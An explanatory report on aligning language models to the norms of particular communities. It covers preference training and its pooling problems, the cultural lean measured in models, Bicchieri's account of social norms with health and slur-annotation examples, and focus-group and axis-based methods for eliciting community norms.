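# Aligning language models to the values of particular communities in healthcare, justice and other high-stakes uses

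## What is community-grounded alignment, and what is it an alternative to?

Community-grounded alignment means making a language model follow the norms and values of a specified group, such as the patients of a clinic, the members of an online forum or the residents of a district. Developers learn these norms and values by asking the group's members or observing what they do. A value is something a person or group holds to be good or important, such as privacy or family duty. A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it. Community-grounded alignment is an alternative to the usual approach, in which developers train one model for everybody on the pooled judgments of paid annotators or on principles that their own staff wrote.

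It is difficult for one model to serve everybody because the same question can need different answers in different communities. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, imagine a question about losing weight asked in a medical advice forum, a peer support community and an academic discussion. In the medical forum, a good reply gives a safe rate of weight loss and asks about illnesses and medication. If the support community is for people with eating disorders, a calorie target could feed the illness, so a good reply leaves out the numbers and asks how the person is coping. Academics would want the trial evidence and would find a doctor's reassuring tone out of place. The physiology is the same in all three settings, and Gerard and Volkova attribute the difference to what the words mean to people in each place and the harm they can do there.

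### The developer's standard

The general standard for a good answer dates to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They worked at the AI developer Anthropic and chose the three words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what they wanted. A follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), calls the definition pragmatic. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and wrote that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for the definition.

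The word "harmless" gives little guidance until someone specifies what counts as harm. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that suggests a bar for the evening in a region where the law or local opinion forbids drinking. No developer could list every such case beforehand, so the paper compares training to a contract that leaves most contingencies open. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, object on political grounds to relying on minimal values that nearly everyone in a liberal society accepts. They argue that this hides the question of who decides which behaviour is desirable and keeps that decision out of democratic debate. Someone still makes that decision, and examining the training procedure can help identify them.

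### Training on preference pairs

A language model starts out as a predictor of text: engineers train it on a very large body of writing to guess what comes next. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case examples of good answers. Judgments of better and worse enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and an annotator marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. On many such pairs engineers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

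P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). An even split gives a gap of zero. In the last step, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that engineers can skip the separate reward model, because the rewards can be calculated from the best model under the objective just described. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. This shared term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a quantity that engineers can optimise directly on the pairs. Each update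 makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, most strongly where the model still ranks the two wrongly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler and takes less computation than the older procedure, but it uses judgments from the same people.

Those people can be few. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, with about 40 contractors. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor. Its researchers wrote the labelling instructions and decided edge cases in a shared chat room, while its customers supplied the prompts. In a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers acknowledged these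 influences and did not claim that the contractors, the customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. They suggested training models that could take on the preferences of particular groups.

### Training on a constitution

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of the human labelling with a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its answers. The model first answers prompts that tend to draw out harmful replies, then critiques and revises each answer using one principle at a time. After several rounds with different principles, engineers fine-tune a model on the final revisions. The fine-tuned model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These picks serve as preference data, and training continues as before. AI supplied the labels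 only for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness.

The judgments therefore come from whoever writes the principles, about ten in this case, and from the model that applies them. Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They thought a larger set of stakeholders should rework the principles and adapt them to the model's use and location. In a later project, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public did propose and vote on principles. A constitution partly answers Schwerzmann and Campolo's complaint, because outsiders can read and dispute ten principles but not tens of thousands of private labels.

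Gerard and Volkova object to using labels or written principles for small or sensitive communities, because both methods presuppose norms that are stable, agreed and easy to put into words. An informal support group may have no money for annotation and no shared vocabulary for its rules, and outsiders who label on its behalf may misunderstand its norms.

### What pooling does to the smaller group

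Combining labels can fail people even when every annotator is careful and honest. Suppose annotators compare two answers to the weight-loss question. The directive answer gives a calorie target and a timetable, while the supportive answer first asks about the person. Community A supplies 70% of the labels and prefers the directive answer in 90% of them. Community B supplies the other 30% and prefers the supportive answer in 80% of them.

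| | Share of labels | Preference for the directive answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 70% | 0.90 | ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 |
| Community B | 30% | 0.20 | ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 |
| Pooled | 100% | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.69 | ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80 |

The pooled gap is positive, so training favours the directive answer, and B's members get a reply that four in five of them reject. The standard reward model scores a prompt and an answer without information about who judged the answer, so B's disagreement is treated as noise. Sorensen (2025) makes this point about current preference training in general in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*.

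Training can also exaggerate a majority preference. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds in favour of the directive answer at the optimum are exp(0.80/β). With β at 1, the model gives that answer 69% of the time, in line with the labels. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 3,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives the supportive answer.

Because A is more united than B, B would have to supply over 57% of the labels to reverse the result. With a separate model for each community, 87% of the judgments would agree with the answer that the judge's own community receives, compared with 69% under pooling. The other 13% come from internal minorities, the members of each community who disagree with its dominant norm.

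### Whose views models reflect

The two communities are invented, but surveys of real models show that their answers lean towards some populations. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's. They found that models trained on human feedback came closest to wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans, as *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) recounts. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that they also found OpenAI's models agreed best with the demographic groups its annotators came from. Pooling would produce that pattern, but so might the text the models were first trained on.

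In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places populations on two axes by their answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling later versions to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71–81% of countries but did not remove the models' lean toward English-speaking and Protestant European values.

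Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models by American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in its self-expressive half. Their exact positions were unreliable, however. In 42% of the model–question pairs, the noise from random variation and rewording exceeded the differences between models, and a change in the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries lie apart. Most of the twelve models were small or already dated. The finding of a Western lean still holds, but claims about which country a particular model is closest to probably don't.

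Stronger models show the same lean, with exceptions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini gave on ten personal dilemmas in ten countries. The advice was generally more individualist than people's survey answers in those countries, with the largest gap in Nigeria. In Japan it was too collectivist, which fits an old stereotype better than it fits present-day Japanese opinion.

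In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) used 101 questions from the World Values Survey to test whether four models adapt to clues about the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' default answers lay 0.31 to 0.37 away from those of the matching population. Part of that distance is unavoidable, since a single answer cannot match a divided public. Asking in the local language hardly helped, and it slightly widened the gap for three of the four models. Naming the user's country narrowed the gap by 0.007 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.038 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest reduction among the four. When the researchers instead asked the models to predict how a person from the country would answer, these reductions rose to 0.073 and 0.075. The two models evidently have more information about populations than they use when answering people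 from those populations. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether a model should change its answer because of the user's country.

The newest measurement, *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), finds that the neutral point of a model's political answers shifts with the language of the prompt. Languages cluster by neutral point, but the clusters match Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations barely better than chance. A developer who prompts in a community's language has little reason to expect answers that reflect that community's outlook.

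Preference training may be part of the cause. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 70-billion-parameter model's answers kept 70–87% of the real spread of opinion in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, but only 11–60% elsewhere. Alignment training had widened this difference. A smaller family of models showed little difference at any stage of training, so the effect is not universal.

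In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found a way the lean can perpetuate itself. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts, with most of the answers differing along the two axes of the map. They then compared these choices with the answers that 21 models wrote to the same prompts. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This matters for training because models usually write the answers that annotators compare. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and every candidate reply is secular, a religious annotator has no way to record a preference for consolation in faith. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none with traditional values, or none with survival values. Asking the model to write four replies that represent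 diverse values raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%. Recruiting annotators from a neglected community is therefore not enough if the answers they compare all express the same values.

### Everyone, a community or one person

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, distinguish three levels at which developers can align a model. The prevailing practice is to align it to everyone, which works well for general abilities and leaves developers with one system to test and correct. Some standards, most obviously factual accuracy, also have a fair claim to apply everywhere. The drawback is that when everyone's values are pooled, majority norms outweigh minority ones.

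Aligning a model to each individual avoids averaging people together, but Lin and Wei object that most users leave too little data and that a model for each would cost too much. The eating-disorder group suggests a further objection, since a model fitted to one person's wishes would provide the calorie target that person asks for, and the group keeps its norm to prevent that.

Lin and Wei therefore favour the level of the community. Each person's behaviour is noisy, but combining many members' behaviour gives a usable signal and preserves differences between groups. The weakness is that members of a group disagree with each other. In Lin and Wei's own data from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit, the average entropy of members' preferences was 1.54, where 0 means unanimity and an even split over four options gives 2. That is a lot of disagreement for groups that people joined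 by choice. The choice of group is also open to dispute. Sorensen found that clusters of people with similar value profiles predicted their judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups, so "women over 60" may be a poor unit even where it is a convenient one. When OpenAI's researchers suggested models for particular groups in 2022, they warned that such models could still affect the wider society.

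A developer can combine the levels, for instance with common rules on accuracy, a community's norms on tone and content, and personal settings within those limits.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the wider aim of aligning models to people's differing values instead of to one averaged set. Sorensen defines three forms of it. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers; the name comes from the Overton window, the span of opinions a public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model takes a perspective on request and answers faithfully from it. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

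Each form has a drawback. Presenting a range of reasonable answers requires someone to decide which answers qualify, and a careless choice makes weak views look as well supported as strong ones. Steering a model toward a group's views can reduce the group to a stereotype. Matching a population's views means repeating its harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

Community-grounded alignment needs steerable pluralism, with the model steered to answer from the community's perspective. The other kinds of pluralism don't work as ways of answering Community B, whose members want the supportive answer every time. An Overton-pluralistic reply would include the calorie target alongside the supportive answer, and a distributional model would give the target to one in five people who ask. Developers can steer a model with a prompt or build a separate model for each community, in which case only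 the collection of models is pluralistic.

The spread of opinion still matters at an earlier point, when developers work out what the community's norm is and how many members reject it. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that developers can measure this spread by having a model simulate the members. A model can match a population's overall answers exactly while assigning the differences within it to the wrong groups. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and also tested versions of some that were fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. The typical score was 0.83 out of 1 for closeness to each group's answers, but only 0.06 for whether the right groups differed from one another. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models also put the differences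 between societies at less than half their measured size, although the human figures came from convenience samples. For now, developers have to ask a community's members what its norms are.

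## What is a community, and when does it have a norm?

Before asking a community about its norms, developers have to decide who its members are and what counts as a norm. Both decisions affect what a model learns, and researchers make them differently.

### What studies call a community

Some researchers start from demographic groups. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) uses a sociological definition of a community as a set of people whose demographic, economic, cultural, political or emotional ties give them a strong sense of collective identity. Its focus groups included 44 people in the United States, with separate sessions for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Members of each demographic group share a history of marginalisation, so it makes sense to ask them which chatbot answers are insulting. They may share little else, and most have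 never met. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are "large and multifaceted", and an African American woman could have qualified for two of them.

In the Reddit forums that Lin and Wei studied, people gather around a common interest, and moderators remove posts that break the rules. Members who post or vote are easy to observe, but researchers who rely on forums miss silent readers, people who left because they disliked the norms, and whatever members do elsewhere.

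Nations are the usual unit in survey research. A country's residents share its laws, schools and institutions, and surveys such as the World Values Survey already cover them. But a national average can hide regional, ethnic and religious differences.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, use a stricter unit, the cultural community, whose members have long experience of the same culture. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, accepting only those whose nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, language, family background and self-identified culture agreed. This makes membership credible, but it can exclude recent immigrants and people of mixed background, who use the same clinics and courts as everyone else.

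For a clinic or a legal aid office, the natural community is the people it serves, who share a place and a need. The nearest example in research on norms is *Women are more likely to expect social sanctions for open defecation* (Kuang, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), a survey of toilet use among 2,427 people on the edges of cities in Tamil Nadu, India. It treated each of 75 census wards as a community. Houses in such areas stand close together and neighbours know each other well. Of those surveyed, 77% said someone would react to a person who defecated in the open, and most of those expected a scolding. Women's odds of expecting a reaction were 1.77 times men's. Members of scheduled castes, groups historically treated as untouchable, had about half the odds of people from general castes. If neighbours differ this much, a clinic's patients may differ more, since they can use the same clinic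 for years without caring what the other patients think.

### Preference, value, norm and law

Many researchers, including Bergman and colleagues, use the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), she defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, all things considered. This differs from liking, since someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla.

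A preference can come from a person's values or from other people's opinions. Bicchieri describes a mother who hits her child in public because the other parents hit theirs and she fears they would look down on her if she didn't. She chooses to hit the child, and in that sense prefers it, but she is following a norm and may see nothing good in it.

Laws are codified rules with formal penalties. People enforce social norms informally, through gossip or exclusion, and sometimes not at all. Laws and norms can conflict. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), Bicchieri imagines a culture where the law forbids bribing officials and many people condemn bribery, yet it is common and tolerated.

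These distinctions affect how developers should interpret preference pairs. An annotator's choice shows which answer they preferred, but not whether they preferred it because of a value, a norm or smoother wording. Yao and colleagues make a similar point, so they asked participants to state their value priorities directly.

### When a norm exists

Bicchieri's 2006 definition concerns a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough members know that the rule applies to S and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two expectations:

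- **Empirical expectation:** enough other people follow R in situations like S.
- **Normative expectation:** enough other people think that one ought to follow R, and may punish or reward accordingly.

The "ought" has to express an obligation. Friends who think someone ought to lose weight for their health do not usually punish the person for failing to, so their advice is not a norm in this sense.

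A norm exists if enough people have this conditional preference, and people follow the norm if enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. A norm can therefore exist without being followed. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay. An observer would have seen no one returning favours, but the norm of returning them explains why people worked at night.

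How much conformity counts as "enough" varies from person to person. Suppose each of 100 mothers in a village would feed her baby only breast milk if she expected at least 60 of the others to do so and to think it right. If they all expect this of 80 others, they all do it, and the expectation proves correct. If they all expect it of only 20, none does, and the low expectation seems justified too. The same conditional preferences can therefore lead to opposite habits, depending on what the mothers expect of each other.

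Other shared behaviour lacks one or both conditions. People follow a *custom* because it meets a need, such as putting up umbrellas in the rain, and they follow a *moral rule* from conviction, whatever others do. A *descriptive norm*, which despite its name is a kind of behaviour and not a description of one, depends only on empirical expectations. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) explains that such expectations are enough for drivers who want to avoid a crash, since they need only know which side of the road others use. When a rule asks people to give something up for the group, however, they usually also need to expect disapproval if they refuse.

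Rival accounts equate norms with recurring behaviour, or with beliefs about what people should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* argues that both only partly explain conformity. Recurring behaviour can be just a habit, such as brushing one's teeth, and beliefs about what people should do often don't predict what they do. Bicchieri's account avoids both problems but makes norms harder to detect, because researchers have to find out what people expect of one another.

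### A health example: feeding infants in Mali

The World Health Organization recommends that babies under six months receive only breast milk. Bicchieri, Das and colleagues surveyed the mothers of 976 children under two in two regions of Mali for *Examining norms and social expectations surrounding exclusive breastfeeding* (2021). Only 19% of the children had been fed this way, so the common habit was to give babies other food or drink as well.

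A custom can continue even when the people who follow it privately disagree with it. In Alive & Thrive's interview *How trendsetters and soap operas can help us change child feeding behaviors*, Bicchieri explained that mothers-in-law make most decisions about infants' food in Mali. She called giving babies tea a custom that rests on a norm of obeying one's mother-in-law. Every young mother in a village could therefore think tea is a bad idea and still give it to her baby.

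The researchers asked mothers what they thought others did and approved of, to find out whether exclusive breastfeeding itself depended on expectations. Mothers who thought most others breastfed exclusively were 22 percentage points more likely to do so themselves. For those who thought most people approved, the difference was 10 points. But people tend to assume that others act as they do, so mothers' own breastfeeding might explain their beliefs about others. The researchers therefore told each respondent one of four versions, chosen at random, of a story about Mariam, a new mother who had moved to the community a year earlier. The table shows the approximate chance that a respondent predicted that Mariam would breastfeed exclusively.

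| | Few people think a good mother should | Most people think a good mother should |
|---|---|---|
| Few mothers there do it | 40% | 49% |
| Most mothers there do it | 78% | 80% |

Changing what other mothers did in the story raised the prediction by 31 to 38 points, while changing what people approved of raised it by 2 to 9. Bicchieri, Das and colleagues conclude that exclusive breastfeeding is mainly a descriptive norm. The result calls for some caution, because respondents were predicting the behaviour of a fictional woman, and even for the least favourable story they predicted twice the real rate. The story also mentioned approval by people in general, and if mothers-in-law decide how a baby is fed, their approval might count for much more.

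The experiment suggests that many mothers would breastfeed exclusively if they thought others did. A developer who recorded only how mothers feed their babies might miss this and conclude that the community has a norm against exclusive breastfeeding.

### Describing a norm and endorsing it

Researchers can establish that a group has a norm without approving of it. In *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) explain how to test whether child marriage is a social norm in a given place, and they also call it a violation of human rights. They classify the practice in order to end it, because parents who marry off a daughter when they cannot afford to keep her need different help from parents who fear what other families will say.

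Members can also follow a norm they do not endorse. *Diagnosing Norms* reports that 89% of women in Sudan had undergone genital cutting in 2006, but only 24% supported it. In Chad in 2004, the figures were 45% and 49%. The surveys had not asked women what they expected of one another, so Bicchieri could not explain the gap in Sudan. Women might have known that others also opposed cutting but felt forced to comply, or they might never have considered an alternative. They might also have wrongly believed that other women supported the norm, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

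Saying that a community "accepts" something is ambiguous, because its members may approve of it, put up with it or be afraid to object. A language model can report a norm, for example by telling a doctor that local families usually expect to hear a prognosis before the patient does, or act on it by withholding the prognosis from a patient who asks for it. Developers who align a model to a community therefore have to judge both whether a norm exists and whether the model should follow it.

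### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement among members

Some groups reclaim slurs used against them, turning the words into signs of pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether members of such groups agree in their judgments of posts containing these slurs. They selected 100 online posts for each of three slurs, directed at Black people, gay people and women. Twenty-one annotators from the targeted groups judged the posts, nine for the slur against women and six for each of the others. For each post, they said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group and if the author did not.

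The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. They consider 0.80 high. Agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question for any of the slurs, and it was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a group member's post. In interviews, seven annotators described how upbringing, native language and age affected their views. Those who had judged the slur against women said that older people mostly use it as an insult, while younger people are more likely to reclaim it. Chance and colleagues argue that a community has "no singular belief system", particularly on a subject this personal.

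The study is strong evidence against treating a few members' labels as the group's judgment. It is weaker evidence that the groups have no norms, because the researchers recruited only a few annotators, through networks for people working in AI, and some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. For example, one use of the slur against women referred to an actual dog, and one person read a post as a Beyoncé reference while another read it as nonsense.

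The annotators also gave only their own judgments, not what they expected other members to do or approve of. The study therefore measured private opinion, which can vary widely even when everyone recognises a norm. For example, members can share a rule about who may say a word and still disagree about particular posts. There are hints of such a rule in the study. For the slurs against Black and gay people, annotators tended to report fewer posts when they thought the author belonged to the targeted group. Both people interviewed about the slur against Black people thought that only members of the group should use it.

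### People with several communities

The same interviews show how memberships overlap. One trans interviewee did not use the slur against gay people because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans, although the study counted both groups as part of one LGBTQIA+ community. An annotator of the slur against women was uncomfortable judging posts that also contained slurs against groups the annotator did not belong to.

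Bicchieri deals with overlapping communities through the *reference network*, the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone in a particular decision, whether or not they live nearby. In *Diagnosing Norms* she cites a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his "dishonored" daughter. He cared about the honour code of relatives and friends in his home village, and his Italian neighbours' norms did not affect him. The case also shows that identifying a person's reference network does not tell us whether anyone should defer to it.

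Suppose a woman who has just learned that she has HIV asks a clinic's chatbot whether to tell her family. Her relatives treat illness as a family matter, while her support group expects each member to decide alone. Both norms apply to her, and the clinic serves people from both groups. Bicchieri's account predicts that she will follow the people who matter most to her in this decision. It doesn't establish whose norm she ought to follow, so the chatbot would have to ask her whose expectations she cares about, and why.

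### Norms that are changing

Some norms change all at once. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and the change went smoothly because every driver expected the others to switch too. A social norm is harder to drop because people have to believe that others are giving it up and that nobody will punish them for doing the same. According to *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* (2023), sanctions are a key sign of a social norm, so developers could look for sanctions when practice is already shifting. A bias towards tradition can also preserve a norm that people dislike, as it did in a study described in ASU News' *New research* (2025).

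During such a period, behaviour, private opinion and expectations can conflict, so a developer's answer will depend on which one they measure and when. Old forum posts or survey answers may record a norm that people have since abandoned.

A model can also influence the change. If the predictions about Mariam are a guide, a chatbot that tells new mothers that most women nearby give their babies water will discourage exclusive breastfeeding, even if the statement is accurate. Bicchieri, Das and colleagues recommend instead telling mothers that many others in the community have started to breastfeed exclusively or soon intend to, which a chatbot could honestly say only where it was true.

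### National values that groups dispute

Disagreement within a community becomes a larger problem when the community is a whole country. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its demographic subgroups. They also found that the values participants endorsed in questionnaires only weakly matched the ones they prioritized in concrete situations, and that these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Two ethnic groups in Singapore could therefore both endorse family duty in a survey but disagree about whether it obliges a daughter to accept the treatment her parents choose.

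Practices vary within countries too. *Sanitation and Religion in South Asia* (2018) reports that open defecation is more common in rural places with a larger share of Hindu households, and that differences in wealth do not explain this. Both Hindus and non-Hindus were more likely to defecate in the open if they lived among Hindus than if they lived among non-Hindus. Nation and religion are therefore not quite enough to define the community here, because neighbours also matter.

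The pattern does not establish what kind of practice open defecation is. In 2016 Bicchieri used it as an example of a custom. In 2021 she and her colleagues wrote that researchers in India had identified it as a descriptive norm, which fits the influence of neighbours better.

### Is there one thing to align a model to?

There is a good case that "the community's values" can refer to something definite. On Bicchieri's account, a norm consists of conditional preferences and mutual expectations, so it can exist even when private opinions differ. People who disagree about whether queueing is a good idea still know how others will react if they push in. Yao and colleagues add that individual preferences cannot determine how to behave where relationships and shared expectations matter. For example, someone deciding what to say at a funeral needs to know what the other mourners expect.

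The objection to speaking of "a community's values" is that the phrase covers many norms and values, which members hold to different degrees. Yao and colleagues themselves define the target as a distribution of judgments within a community, not as one shared profile. A person's reference network also changes with the decision. A mother may look to her mother-in-law about feeding a baby and to an online forum about returning to work, so no single membership list covers both. A developer who writes down one set of values for everyone will probably record those of the members who were easiest to reach.

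This objection is convincing about a community's values as a whole, but much less so about particular norms. Research can establish whether a clinic's patients expect relatives to join a consultation, provided that developers specify which patients, what kind of consultation and when, and ask about expectations as well as opinions. Sometimes they will find that the patients have no common expectation, so the model has no community norm to follow. The developer then has to choose another basis for the model's answers, such as a general professional standard or the wishes of the person asking.

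## How do researchers ask a community for its norms?

Elicitation means finding out a group's norms or values by asking its members, through surveys, interviews, votes or group discussion. Few people have thought much about how a chatbot should behave, so researchers have to give them something to respond to. They then have to turn the responses into a form engineers can use in training. Five methods developed between 2022 and 2025 differ mainly in how much of this work participants do.

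### Judging sample conversations

In STELA, the focus-group study of four American communities, the researchers chose what participants discussed and wrote the rules themselves. Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind held the sessions between December 2022 and March 2023.

The researchers first asked experts on abuse against each group to list themes, such as the insinuation that Latinos in the United States are there illegally. A language model then played both sides of conversations in which a user coaxes a chatbot into an inappropriate reply on one of these themes. The researchers picked 6 to 10 conversations for each session from hundreds per theme, looking for ambiguous cases that would show where participants saw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies.

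Each of the eight focus groups had four to six members. Before meeting, the members rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were on a seven-point scale and gave reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute video discussion, and members rated each reply again after talking about it. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate, and the chatbot replies that five years in industry make the engineer ineligible. Members of the Southeast Asian groups objected that this reply jumped to a conclusion and could discourage someone from further study. One thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and suggested where to ask.

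Two of the researchers then turned their notes into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers drafted the rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." They compared their lists, kept any rule that only one of them had found, and merged similar rules from different sessions. Outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said. This process produced 38 rules.

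A participant's remark changes during these steps. The participant objected to one reply, but the resulting rule covers every reply to every user. Merging rules from different communities changes the content further. The women's groups had a rule against making "too many assumptions" about the user, and two other communities had similar rules about users' preferences. The merged rule forbids the chatbot to assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user states it. Under that rule, the chatbot could not guess that someone asking about school meals has a child, although the women's wording would have allowed it.

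Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with three sets written by AI developers: Anthropic's for Claude, DeepMind's for Sparrow (an earlier research chatbot) and Meta's for Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. For six of those categories, the table shows the percentage of each set's rules that fell into it.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
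| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Participants wanted balanced answers that cite sources and admit uncertainty, while the developers were more concerned with preventing harm. The method probably explains part of this difference. The sample conversations were about prejudice and left out the most toxic cases, so participants had little reason to bring up weapons or the right to privacy. The categories also overlap. The researchers filed a rule against prejudice towards ethnic or religious groups under "impartial", though their definition of "harmless" covers stereotypes and attacks on people's identity. The gap between the two rows depends somewhat on how they sorted such rules.

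The communities agreed on several points, including that the chatbot should support factual statements with sources. Only Latino participants wanted it to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and only African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. Such details are the best argument for focus groups, because a developer writing general rules would probably not think of them. But participants never proposed rules themselves or had to reach agreement, and Bergman and colleagues say that the process was not fully participatory or deliberative.

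### Choosing the dimensions

*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that researchers influence what participants say when they pick the examples and themes. It instead asks participants for *axes*, the dimensions on which people should judge a model in a particular use. An axis names a quality without specifying how much of it is desirable. For a model used as a history tutor, "cultural context" could be an axis, and wanting a lot of it would be a preference. The approach began in Soni's 2024 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Addressing Misalignment in Language Model Deployments through Context-Specific Evaluations*.

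The process has four steps:

1. **Familiarise.** Participants learn what the model is for and how to label its replies. They practise on an unrelated subject, so that the examples don't suggest answers.
2. **Interact.** They talk to the model about whatever they like within its intended use.
3. **Reflect.** They label the replies in their own words and then group the labels.
4. **Discuss.** They meet to agree which qualities matter most, define them and attach examples.

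Soni and colleagues tried this on a history tutor for high-school students, with one group of 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and another of 15 professionals in India. Six of the students and 12 of the professionals took part in the final discussion. The students asked the tutor about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X and the history of the American South, and the professionals asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir.

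All the students labelled the same short account of Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both the students and the Indian group often wrote "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students meant racial and cultural framing. Researchers who only counted labels would have mistaken these for the same complaint. Asking participants to define their own terms prevents this mistake. STELA's researchers had to rely on their notes and the expert review to avoid it.

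The students agreed on six axes and the Indian group on eleven. Both wanted to judge the tutor on its sources, its empathy, the difficulty of its language and whether it covered the perspectives of different groups. For sources, the students wanted variety or a stated origin, while the Indian group also wanted answers to indicate which powers backed a source. Only the Indian group had axes for whether the tutor tells students how to think, which school of history it follows, and whether it corrects a false premise in a question. The students discussed how far the tutor should look beyond the user's own country. One thought that an American who asks about "the first President" should hear about George Washington, but that an answer on the invention of printing should include Korea and China as well as Gutenberg.

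These lists are weak evidence about Americans or Indians in general, because Soni and colleagues did not choose the groups to be representative, and men were over-represented in both. The Indian group met online and lost time to technical problems, which may help explain its longer list. Two of its axes, "specificity" and "completeness", both measure whether an answer covers all the key aspects of a matter, and the group might have merged them with more time.

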